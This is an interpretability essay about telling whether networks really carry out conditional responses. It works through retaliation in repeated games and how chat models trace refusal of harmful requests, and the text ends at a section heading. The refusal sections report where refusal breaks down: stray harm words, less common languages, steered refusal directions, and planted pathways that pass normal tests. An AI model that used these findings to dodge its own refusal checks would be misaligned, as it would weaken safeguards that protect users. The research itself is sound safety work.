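A tester can apply the method to a network in two ways. One is to ask a language model what it would do, but its answer has the same weakness as a person's. The other is to write a history in which the counterpart has defected, give it to the network as input, and see what it does. If the network is deterministic and the input is exactly what it would receive in real play, its output is its real reply. The tester can also restart the network as often as necessary, so that it has no memory of earlier tests.

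In a simple game, staging a known condition, such as a defection, largely solves the problem of unseen behaviour. It doesn't reduce the number of possible histories, and it becomes less reliable when the input is more than a list of moves. A language model also receives instructions and other text, and a staged defection may differ from a real one in some detail that affects the reply.

### Shifting the tendency to defect without touching the reply

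Looking inside might seem to avoid all this counting, but the usual edits can mislead. Steering is a good example, and a small model shows why. Let *d* be 1 if the counterpart defected in the last round and 0 if it did not, and let *p* be the network's probability of defecting now. Suppose that

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*.

The left side is the log odds of defecting. The intercept *b*₀ measures the network's general tendency to defect, and the slope *b*₁ measures how much a defection by the counterpart changes that tendency. A network that retaliates and otherwise cooperates must have *b*₀ well below zero and *b*₀ + *b*₁ well above zero.

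Two hypothetical networks both have *b*₀ = −4. Network A has *b*₁ = 0, so it almost always cooperates. Network B has *b*₁ = 8, so it plays something close to tit-for-tat. The table gives their probabilities of defecting when we add or subtract a steering vector that, when added, raises the log odds of defecting by 8.

| Steering | A, after cooperation | A, after defection | B, after cooperation | B, after defection |
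| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Vector added | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.999% |
| Vector subtracted | 0.0006% | 0.0006% | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Adding the vector only after cooperative rounds raises defection from 1.8% to 98.2% in both networks, including Network A, which never retaliates. Subtracting the vector makes Network B's retaliation disappear. Neither result shows that the vector encodes retaliation, because both edits change only the intercept, *b*₀, and leave Network B's slope at 8.

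To learn about the slope, the researcher has to compare the network's behaviour after a defection with its behaviour after cooperation, then make an edit that should change the difference. Patching can do this if the replaced activations carry only the record of the counterpart's move. Copying that record from a history with a defection into a cooperative one makes Network B defect and leaves Network A's behaviour unchanged.

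A steering vector computed from the same two kinds of history is harder to interpret. In Network B, the activations after a defection contain both a record of what the counterpart did and the resulting push towards defecting, and the vector mixes the two because it is the average difference between the two sets of activations. If adding the vector causes defection through the record, that is evidence of a link from condition to action, but the push alone could also cause defection by shifting the intercept, which is the network's baseline tendency to defect.

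The scale of measurement matters too. Adding 4 to Network B's log odds of defecting raises its probability of defecting from 1.8% to 50% after the counterpart cooperates, but only from 98.2% to 99.97% after the counterpart defects. Measured in probability, the effect seems to depend strongly on what the counterpart did, though the shift in log odds is the same in both cases.

All this holds exactly only when the vector enters at the last step before the output. If it enters earlier, it passes through the network's threshold functions and may also change the slope, which is a reason to measure the effect after both kinds of move.

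The figures from Payne and Alloui-Cros give realistic values for this model. In the first tournament, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini both have an intercept of about −4.8, but their slopes are about 6.5 and 8.2, respectively. Friendly play reveals only the intercept, which is about the same for both.

Some behavioural measures also mix the two quantities. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, pitted language models against 240 classical strategies and counted a retaliation whenever a player defected in the round after its counterpart did. This measure depends on *b*₀ + *b*₁, so a player that always defects gets a perfect score. Their separate score for cooperating in the first round does distinguish such a player from tit-for-tat.

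### When the condition is a broken agreement

So far, the condition has been a single fact about the counterpart's last move. Whether someone has broken an agreement depends on both what the parties agreed and what happened. Suppose that Anna and Ben fish in the same bay and agree each evening whether Ben will fish in the north or the south the next day. Anna wants her network to retaliate exactly when he fishes in the wrong place. Let *a* be 0 if they agreed on the north and 1 if they agreed on the south, and let *x* be 0 if he went north and 1 if he went south.

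The simplest design would give each fact its own effect and add the two. The network would retaliate when *f*(*a*) + *g*(*x*) is above some threshold θ, with any functions *f* and *g* one likes. For this to work, four things must hold:

- *f*(0) + *g*(1) > θ, because he should have gone north and went south;
- *f*(1) + *g*(0) > θ, because he should have gone south and went north;
- *f*(0) + *g*(0) ≤ θ, because he went north as agreed;
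- *f*(1) + *g*(1) ≤ θ, because he went south as agreed.

Adding the first two inequalities gives *f*(0) + *f*(1) + *g*(0) + *g*(1) > 2θ, but adding the last two shows that the same sum is at most 2θ. No choice of *f*, *g* and θ satisfies both, so somewhere the network must do more than add the two facts' separate effects.

The proof only works if the agreement sometimes forbids the north and sometimes forbids the south. If the north is always allowed and the south is only sometimes forbidden, the network can detect a breach by adding one point if the south is forbidden and one if Ben goes there, then retaliating if the total is above one and a half. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with a standing agreement to cooperate, the agreement *a* never changes, so Ben's move *x* alone decides whether the network retaliates.

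Mismatches are easy for a network to compute. It can add two simple threshold functions, max(0, *a* − *x*) and max(0, *x* − *a*), and the sum is 1 if the facts differ and 0 if they match. Mismatches are harder for a researcher to detect, because their effects can cancel in an average. Changing Ben's location from north to south switches retaliation on if the agreement was for the north, but switches it off if the agreement was for the south. A researcher who patched in this change on many days, half with each agreement, would find no change in the overall rate of retaliation, even though each patch switched retaliation on or off.

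Running all four combinations of *a* and *x* avoids this problem. Let *R*(*a*, *x*) be the score in favour of retaliating, and calculate *R*(0, 1) + *R*(1, 0) − *R*(0, 0) − *R*(1, 1). The result is zero if *R* is a sum of separate effects of *a* and *x*, and 2 if *R* is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. No such cancellation arises with the cheese, since moving its marker should draw the agent to the new spot whatever else is going on.

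Probes need the same care, because the activations may contain perfect records of both the agreement and Ben's location without the network ever comparing them. A linear probe that detects the breach itself is better evidence. By the proof above, such a probe could not work from two separate records, so some earlier step must have combined them. That step may still be an accident, because a layer with many arbitrary thresholds can make the breach readable even if nothing later in the network uses it.

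### Replies that leave no activations to read

A researcher may know the exact condition but have only records of normal play. Suppose a network contains the activation *u* = max(0, 2*d* − 1), which is 0 after a cooperation and 1 after a defection. The network's log odds of defecting are −4 + *vu*, where *v* is a weight. The network is Network A from before if *v* = 0, and Network B if *v* = 8.

As long as the counterpart cooperates, *u* is 0 and *v* has no effect, so every activation in one network exactly equals the corresponding activation in the other. No probe can distinguish the two networks from these records, however many games they cover. The networks differ only in one weight, which anyone can read off here. In a network with billions of weights, a researcher would first have to find the relevant ones and work out what they do together.

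A contingent response is more likely than a target to be missing from the data used to train a probe. Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 levels of Sokoban, and the agent had boxes to push in every one. A probe for retaliation trained on 3,000 games between cooperators would have no examples to learn from, because neither player would defect.

A network might work out its reply in advance. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied stores information about its own follow-up before the opponent has replied. An agent that considered a possible defection before each move could likewise represent its response in its activations. But a policy can earn the same payoffs by computing its reply only after a defection, so the absence of such activations is weak evidence that the network would not retaliate.

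The tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran show how some conditional responses can go unobserved. In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, and GPT-4o-mini made 194 decisions without ever defecting first. Their table of conditional responses has no entry for what it does after exploiting a counterpart or after mutual defection. The entry for its response to being exploited is based on six occasions. It retaliated on five of them, and each of those matches ended before it could choose whether to forgive.

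The obvious way to get the missing activations is to stage the condition. If the condition is a move in a simple game, this only requires changing one letter of the input. If it is that another company has secretly broken a contract, the researcher has to invent convincing evidence of the breach. When the trigger is hidden, the researcher can't stage it because they don't know what it is.

### How unused threats fade

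Another difficulty is that the network may not contain a contingent response at all. Evolutionary game theory, which studies populations in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common, has a well-known result about threats that nobody tests. García and van Veelen describe simple strategies by three numbers: the probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after the counterpart cooperates, and after the counterpart defects. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0) and always-cooperate is (1, 1, 1), so they differ only in how they respond to defection.

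If a population contains only these two strategies and nobody makes mistakes, nobody ever defects. The third number then has no effect on anyone's payoff, so selection does not act on it. Always-cooperate can become more common by chance alone, which biologists call neutral drift. Once there are enough unconditional cooperators, a player that always defects can do well by exploiting them.

The payoffs given earlier determine when defectors can spread. Let *s* be the share of tit-for-tat players and δ the probability of another round. A rare defector averages 5 points a round against an always-cooperator and 5 − 4δ against a tit-for-tat player, which it can exploit only once. Its overall average is 5 − 4δ*s*, which exceeds the 3 points everyone else gets when *s* is below 1/(2δ). If δ is 0.9, defectors start to spread once always-cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population.

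*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005) describes the full cycle, from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back. García and van Veelen report more generally that if the repeated dilemma is likely enough to continue, then at any equilibrium some harmless-looking change makes it possible for a strategy to spread that could not have spread before. In their simulations, which put no limit on how complex strategies could become, populations also moved back and forth between cooperation and defection.

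Mistakes lead players to carry out threats that would otherwise go unused. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, model players who occasionally make the wrong move. One slip between two tit-for-tat players starts a long series of retaliations, and over a very long game their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25 a round. An always-cooperator among them still averages close to 3, so selection favors it over tit-for-tat.

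Win-stay, lose-shift fares better. If a player using it defects by accident against an always-cooperator, it scores 5 and keeps defecting. In a population that plays win-stay, lose-shift, always-cooperators therefore die out, because they average about 1.5 a round while the others get nearly 3. The strategy's continued defection against cooperators survives because mistakes keep triggering it and it scores well when they do.

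Selection on a reply can be weak even when the reply is sometimes used. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* (2020) considers a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that very rarely defects. Its rule for what to do after its own defections hardly affects its results, so evolution may take especially long to improve that rule.

Training a network by rewarding high scores should shape its replies much as evolution would. It changes a reply according to how much the reply affects the score and how often the situation arises. If the counterpart never defects, the score creates no pressure to learn retaliation or to keep it. The analogy is imperfect because a network uses the same weights for many histories, so training on friendly rounds can make retaliation more or less likely as a side effect.

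Weight decay, a common training method, would steadily weaken an unused contingent response in the small example above. It shrinks all weights slightly at each step unless the training data counteract it. Suppose that Network B has learned to retaliate against defectors and then trains only with cooperators. Its activation *u* is always 0, so the data no longer counteract the decay of *v*. If each step shrinks *v* by one part in 100,000, it falls from 8 to 4 after about 69,000 steps. The network is then as likely to forgive a defection as to punish it, although its play with cooperators has not changed.

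Training can also leave parts of a target untested, as it did with the maze agent's choice between cheese and corner. But the agent had to reach the right place in every maze, so training kept correcting its ability to get there. Training stops correcting a threat when everyone behaves. Adding occasional random moves to training helps with the slips those moves often produce, but does little for a betrayal after twenty rounds of trust if such a run rarely occurs by chance.

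### Retaliation as the goal of punishing defectors

One could object that retaliation is just another target. On this view, an agent that retaliates has the goal of seeing defectors punished, and researchers could look for this goal as they looked for the cheese.

It is reasonable to describe punishing defectors as pursuing a target, the state "every defector has been punished", but this doesn't make the evidence easier to get. That state already holds in any history without a defection, so the agent has nothing to do. Testing the claim still requires starting from the same off-path histories, in which somebody has defected and not yet been punished. The researcher also still has to check that the agent doesn't punish cooperators.

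A stronger version of the objection is that a network could keep something like a list of defectors, with a marker on each, and punish whoever has a marker. Moving the marker from one player to another would then redirect the punishment, much as editing the cheese channels redirected the maze agent. That would be good evidence about how the network chooses whom to punish, but it wouldn't show whether a real defection places the marker, or whether anything else does.

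An agent that really had the goal of punishing defectors would also do more than respond to defection. If it could not use its usual punishment, it should look for another. It might even provoke a defection to have someone to punish, and a counterpart would have good reason to ask about that before signing an agreement.

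## Tracing the link from condition to response, with refusal as the best-measured case

An agent that punishes defectors needs some internal link between registering a defection and punishing it. Researchers have measured such a link most closely for a different conditional response, the refusal of harmful requests by chat models. Developers train these models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. Here the condition *K* is the set of inputs that contain a harmful request, and the response *r* is to refuse. A model that implements this pair refuses exactly when the request is harmful.

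Refusal is easier to trace than retaliation because its condition lies in the request itself, not in a history of moves. Safety training also rewards a model for refusing, whereas Ben does worse by punishing Anna whenever his threat is strong enough to deter her. Because that training includes many harmful requests, the response doesn't fade through disuse, and researchers have plenty of examples to study. Researchers can therefore use refusal to study how a network connects a condition to an action, but it is poor evidence about whether a network would carry out a threat that leaves it worse off.

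### How closely refusal follows harm

The behaviour of trained models suggests that they apply the condition "the request is harmful" only roughly. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a Llama model on ordinary instructions plus 256 safety examples whose answers gave a standard apology and then a reason for refusing. The model then complied with only 2% of new harmful requests, but it also complied with only about 40% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

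Kim and Kim then trained the model on the same requests with the apologies removed and only the reasons left. Compliance with the harmless look-alikes rose to 65%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Both versions learned from the same examples of what to refuse, so the choice of examples is not enough to determine which condition a network learns.

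A single word can also shift refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) ended each of 130 harmful requests with a harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request. Refusals rose in all eight models they tested, by 10 to 49 percentage points. They also added the ten words with the strongest effect to 20 harmless requests that one model almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. In nearly all of those refusals, however, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may in effect have been refusing a different request.

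*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that such cues come from harmless wording in harmful training requests, which training pairs with refusal. When the explicitly harmful words are deleted from those requests, the remaining text has activations closer to those of harmless requests the models refuse than to those of harmless requests they answer.

### Where a model registers harm and where it registers refusal

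To see which step goes wrong, researchers have to separate the model's record of the condition from its move towards the response. A language model computes activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. In a chat model, a few fixed tokens follow the user's request and mark the start of the model's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last fixed token.

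A model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so its mistakes are the useful cases for telling whether activations track harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request, and by the model's behaviour at the last of the fixed tokens that follow it. When the model answers a harmful request, its activations at the first position are closer to those for other harmful requests, while at the second they are closer to those for requests it answers.

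Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness vector at the earlier position and a refusal vector at the later one. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Adding either vector makes the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the vectors do different things. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a harmless request, such as making a cake, could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No".

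This test has a weakness, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical word of refusal. If the refusal vector makes such words more likely, it could hide a change in the model's judgement. The researchers accept, in reply to a reader's question, that their refusal direction may produce words of refusal without the model declining to answer. The effect of the harmfulness vector also varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used it to reverse 33% of a Qwen model's answers, but an initial effect in Llama 3.1 disappeared when the test controlled for the size of the vector.

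The separation between harmfulness and refusal also varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for the two in five model families. In Llama 3.1, these directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. Training can narrow the gap between registering harm and refusing. When Chua and colleagues trained the model to activate both directions on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones, the directions became much more alike in the targeted layers.

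### The same harm signal in six languages

If the two steps are separate, the first could work in every context while the second works only in some. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for this in Sarvam-30B, a language model built for English and the major Indian languages. Such models often refuse a request in English but comply with it in a less common language. They also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in Indian languages.

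One study of Sarvam-30B translated 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests into five Indian languages and computed a harm direction for each of these languages and for English. In the middle layers, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had a similarity of about 0.95 with each other. The study also compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it complied. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer and was largest in the last layers.

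The later layers differ more between languages. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of 128 subnetworks, called experts. In layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in all six languages and that the gap arises later, between detection and refusal.

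Their evidence does not rule out a weaker signal as part of the cause. The harm direction points the same way in every language, but the average difference between harmful and harmless requests was 37.4 units long in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. When the researchers added the harm vector at every step of its answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random vector of the same size produced about 13%. We would expect this effect if the later layers worked properly but had received too weak a signal.

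### Matched requests and growing subspaces

Finding separate directions does not show what the refusal depends on, because a harmful request usually differs from a harmless one in several ways at once, such as the danger it describes, the dishonesty it involves, its topic and its wording. Reblitz-Richardson designed an experiment to separate some of these in OLMo-3, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters.

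The experiment uses "request twins", pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral standing. In one illustrative pair, one request is for help embezzling from an employer and the other is for help managing the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations from one twin into a run on the other and measured how far the activations at the last token before the answer pointed in the refusal direction and in a judgement direction. The judgement direction separates approval from disapproval when the model evaluates an action.

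A full patch carries over everything that differs between the twins. A restricted patch carries over only the part that lies along *k* chosen directions. If *h* and *h*′ are the two twins' activations and *P*ₖ is the projection that keeps this part and discards the rest, the patch replaces *h* with

*h* + *P*ₖ(*h*′ − *h*).

The transfer coefficient *R*(*k*) is the change that the restricted patch produces in a measure, divided by the change that the full patch produces. It is 0 if the chosen directions don't affect the measure and 1 if they reproduce the whole effect. To choose the directions, Reblitz-Richardson compared matched texts with and without moral content, and ranked directions by how much each captured of the variation in the differences between matched texts.

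A small made-up example shows what the coefficient can reveal. Suppose each measure is a weighted sum of the differences between the twins.

| What differs between the twins | Size | Effect on refusal (weight × size) | Effect on judgement (weight × size) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Dishonesty | 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Unfairness | 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
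| Everything else | 4 | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 0.75 × 4 = 3 |
| Total | | 8 | 9 |

Patching harm alone transfers 2/8 = 0.25 of the effect on refusal and 2/9 ≈ 0.22 of the effect on judgement. Patching dishonesty and unfairness as well leaves the refusal share at 0.25 and raises the judgement share to 6/9 ≈ 0.67. Refusal therefore does not depend on the two added facts, although the network has them and uses them for judgement.

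OLMo-3 showed a similar pattern. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs.

| Directions patched | Judgement transfer | Refusal transfer | 95% interval for refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Random directions transferred almost none of the effect, so the effect is specific to the chosen directions. A single harm direction, computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, transferred 0.33 of the effect on refusal. Adding more moral content therefore transferred no more of the effect than harm alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow perception of harm and hardly at all on the wider moral content used in judgement.

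The evidence for a gap between judgement and refusal is suggestive but not firm. The interval for refusal at 16 directions lies well below 0.66, and refusal levelled off in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later. But in a direct comparison of how much of each effect the moral directions transfer, the difference was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs.

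The experiment also measures a number inside the model rather than actual refusals. OLMo-3 is a poor subject for studying refusals because it refused at most about 17% of requests at any level on a scale of increasingly harmful intent. Because the harm direction transfers only a third of the effect, the other two thirds must come from differences between the twins that this direction doesn't capture, some of which could be differences in topic or wording.

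### The contrast with Llama

In Llama 3.1, the same method gave a refusal transfer of 0.85 and a judgement transfer of 0.79. The harm direction alone transferred 0.59. So refusal in Llama appears to depend on much the same broad moral content as judgement. Llama also refused nine out of ten intentionally harmful requests in a baseline test, which fits with its using a broader condition, although the two models differ in many other ways.

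The contrast is smaller than it looks from these numbers. The Llama figures come from layer 12, where OLMo-3's figures are 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a gap of only 0.10. But moral content still carries about twice as much of the effect on refusal in Llama as in OLMo-3. Qwen2.5 falls in between, with a refusal transfer of 0.54 over 19 pairs, too few to tell whether refusal differs from judgement.

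### A narrow cue and the condition people state

OLMo-3's refusal doesn't depend on dishonesty or unfairness, but this isn't obviously a fault. Developers ask models to refuse harmful requests, not every immoral one, so a measure of harm might be exactly the right condition. Still, a network can contain a detailed assessment of a situation while its response depends on only a small part of it. Finding that assessment with a probe is therefore little evidence of what triggers the response. This matters in practice because a cue that usually accompanies the stated condition can also occur without it, as in the balloon example.

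The same could happen with retaliation. Suppose Anna's fishing network is meant to retaliate when Ben breaks their agreement, and every breach in training reduced her catch. The network could learn to retaliate whenever the catch falls. It would pass every test built from ordinary breaches, but it would also punish Ben when a storm reduced the catch and ignore a breach when fish were plentiful. It might also contain an accurate record of the breach that it uses to answer questions about Ben but not to decide whether to retaliate.

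The two conditions, "Ben broke the agreement" and "the catch fell", hold in the same histories during training but in different ones later. A counterpart who assumed the network used the first would be relying on a commitment that the network doesn't have.

### Adding harm and taking it away

Reblitz-Richardson also tested each direction of the swap separately in Llama, with 36 pairs of requests near the point where the model refuses about half the time. At layer 16, patching in activations from the more harmful twin raised the refusal measure by 0.142 (interval 0.086 to 0.212). Patching in activations from the less harmful twin had no detectable effect, with an estimated change of −0.014 (interval −0.084 to 0.052).

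The harmful content at this layer is enough to increase refusal, but refusal does not seem to depend on it. A researcher who tested only for the increase would have found it and might have concluded that the link was established.

The explanation turned out to lie in the timing. When Reblitz-Richardson patched at layers 8, 12 and 14 instead, the less harmful twin's activations did lower the refusal measure, by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.20. The likely reason is that Llama has already settled on refusing by layer 16, so changing the evidence there comes too late. To compare models, Reblitz-Richardson used the score

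*A* = (|effect of adding| − |effect of removing|) / (|effect of adding| + |effect of removing|),

which is positive when adding has the larger effect. Llama's score was 0.82 at layer 16 but −0.28 at layer 12, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.03. OLMo-3's score at layer 12 was −0.54. The apparent peculiarity of Llama was mostly a result of measuring it too late, and the remaining difference between the two models is uncertain.

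Timing explains why removal fails, but not why adding harm still works at layer 16. Later layers may produce a refusal if either the earlier decision or the content at layer 16 supports one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe this kind of either-or arrangement in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They stress that patching in one direction tests whether activations are sufficient for a behaviour, patching in the other tests whether they are necessary, and neither result implies the other.

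A removal may fail because the policy lacks the "only if" and would also refuse harmless requests or punish cooperators. It may also fail because the policy is correct but the patch missed another copy of the information. Running the network on the actual harmless request or cooperative history distinguishes the two explanations.

### A two-way swap test for retaliation

These results suggest how to test for retaliation. The test uses two histories, *h*_C and *h*_D, that are identical except that the counterpart's last move is cooperation in *h*_C and defection in *h*_D. The first step is to run the network on both histories without editing anything and compare *y*, its log odds of defecting next. If *y*(*h*_D) is not much higher than *y*(*h*_C), the network does not retaliate in this context and there is no link to trace. The difference *y*(*h*_D) − *y*(*h*_C) is the slope, which steering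 alone can leave unchanged.

If the network does retaliate, choose activations that seem to record the counterpart's last move and swap them in both directions. Write *y*(*h*_C ← D) for the log odds on the cooperative history with the record from *h*_D patched in, and *y*(*h*_D ← C) for the reverse. The two transfer coefficients are

*R*_add = [*y*(*h*_C ← D) − *y*(*h*_C)] / [*y*(*h*_D) − *y*(*h*_C)],

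*R*_remove = [*y*(*h*_D) − *y*(*h*_D ← C)] / [*y*(*h*_D) − *y*(*h*_C)].

Both are 1 if the record fully determines whether the network retaliates on this pair. Three hypothetical networks show why both are needed. Each holds two copies of the record, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and each copy is 1 after a defection and 0 after cooperation. The table gives each network's probability of defecting before and after a tester swaps just one copy.

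| Log odds of defecting | Defection patched into a cooperative history | Cooperation patched into a history with a defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 + 8 max(*u*₁, *u*₂) | 1.8% → 98.2% | 98.2% → 98.2% |
| −4 + 8 min(*u*₁, *u*₂) | 1.8% → 1.8% | 98.2% → 1.8% |
| −4 + 4(*u*₁ + *u*₂) | 1.8% → 50% | 98.2% → 50% |

The three networks behave identically on real histories. In the top one, either copy is enough to trigger retaliation, so removing just one has no effect. The middle one needs both copies to retaliate, so adding just one has no effect. A tester who only removed a copy in the top network, or only added one in the middle network, would miss the link. Any mismatch between the two coefficients is a reason to look for a second copy. Swapping both copies together brings both coefficients to 1 in all three networks.

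Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active only when others fail. In one case, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so a removal test would show much less than the component normally contributes. The tester should also repeat the swap at several depths because, as the experience with Llama showed, a record can stop mattering once the network has determined its response.

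The pairs also need to separate the condition from whatever usually changes with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the counterpart's move from cooperation to defection also reduces the player's score, from 3 to 0 or from 5 to 1. If a swap carries over both changes, the tester cannot tell which one the network responds to. The tester can construct some histories in which the counterpart defects but the player's score does not fall, and others in which the counterpart cooperates but bad luck lowers the score. A network that follows the commitment as stated should retaliate only when the counterpart defected. If the score and the move have separate directions in the activations, the tester can also patch one at a time, much as Reblitz-Richardson patched progressively larger parts of the moral content.

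The swap has to work in many contexts, such as in early and late rounds, after long cooperation and after quarrels, and under different descriptions of the same game. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a patching result is an average over the population of tests the researcher chose. An average transfer of 0.95 could mean nearly full transfer everywhere, or full transfer in 95% of contexts and none in the rest. For a threat, the second case is worse, because a counterpart who finds one of the exceptions can defect there without punishment. The researcher should report the contexts with the lowest transfer as well as the average.

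### What the swap test can miss

Patching can only reveal what differs between the two histories. If both begin with the same instruction to retaliate against defectors, swapping the last move will not show whether the network would behave differently without it. To find that out, the tester must vary the instruction too.

A patched network may also be in a state that no real input would produce. Suppose two activations are always equal, so that natural inputs give (0, 0) or (1, 1). Replacing only one of them can give (1, 0). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple theoretical setting, exhaustively patching individual coordinates eventually produces such combinations. They are often harmless, but they can trigger parts of the network that play no role in its normal behaviour.

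Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how badly this can mislead. They planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, so the models behaved as before on those prompts. They then edited activations and checked whether successful edits worked through the models' own computation or through the planted pathways. One method they tested searches for the most effective direction to patch. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of that method's successes worked mainly through the planted pathway when the pathway was of an easily visible type. Measuring how unusual the edited activations looked did not reliably identify the false successes.

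Planting the pathways makes the problem worse than usual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on individual units being active outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, though, about 30% of successes were suspect in one difficult test that blocked the search from using the model's main signal. Swapping activations recorded from real histories therefore seems safer than letting a method search for any edit that makes the network retaliate.

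A real mechanism for punishing defectors can be inactive in games between cooperators. A tester who defines "natural" activity from those games alone will mistake real retaliation for a hidden pathway, so the reference runs must include staged defections.

Even if a swap works in both directions and in every context tested, it shows only that the record of the counterpart's move affects the response in those contexts. Something later in the network could still prevent the response in other contexts. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that a refusal a chat model has already computed must still pass a later gate before it appears in the answer.

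## Overrides that keep a working mechanism from deciding the action

An override is a later computation that keeps a working mechanism from determining the action. For example, a gate like the one Zhong and Li found for refusals could also stop a network from retaliating. The two-way swap test can completely fail to detect an override.

A small change to Network B, the imaginary player that almost always retaliates, shows how. As before, *d* is 1 after a defection by the counterpart and 0 otherwise. Let *q* be the number of points that defecting now would cost the network over the rest of the game. Suppose that its probability *p* of defecting follows

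ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −4 + 8*d* − 2*q*.

| Cost of defecting now | Defects after the counterpart cooperates | Defects after the counterpart defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 2 points | 0.03% | 50% |
| 4 points | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

A defection by the counterpart raises the log odds by 8 in every row. Swapping the record of the counterpart's move between two histories also shifts them by 8, in either direction, so both transfer coefficients are 1 whatever the value of the cost term. A researcher who relied on the coefficients would report a perfect link from condition to response even in the last row, where the link still works but the cost term outweighs it, and the network leaves 98% of defections unpunished.

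A trained network would contain no such labelled term, and experiments are needed to find out whether real networks behave this way. The most detailed evidence comes from chess.

### Chess moves that the network finds and then drops

Sandmann and colleagues studied the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. It has 15 layers, numbered from 0. To see which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after a given layer, they used a method called the logit lens. They took the activations after that layer, switched off what all later layers would add, and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities.

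To test whether these readings were meaningful, the researchers had versions of the network stopped at different points play chess against each other. Ratings rose from 351 for the raw input to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The favoured move also changed in a recognisable order. In one puzzle that the network solves with a knight sacrifice, the favoured move went from queen moves to simple captures, then to checks, then to a rook move, and finally to the sacrifice.

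In some puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for positions that call for look-ahead, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only puzzles in which the full network could continue the winning line after the first move, giving each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played.

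They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Again, patching the square where the player's follow-up move lands did far more damage than patching most other squares. Cutting the single attention link from that square to the first move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. A probe could read the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

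In one position, look-ahead worked but did not decide the move. The correct move leads to checkmate on the next turn, but the network gave it a probability of only 5.8%. Cutting the one link reduced that to 1.0%, so look-ahead was making the correct move about six times as likely, and the network still played a different one.

The patching and cutting effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. The researchers attribute this to the low starting probability of the correct move, but a slightly weaker look-ahead signal would also make the effects smaller. A weaker signal could partly explain the failure in some puzzles, but it can't fully explain it, because the correct move did rank first in an earlier layer. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, could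 have displaced it.

### A preference for safe moves

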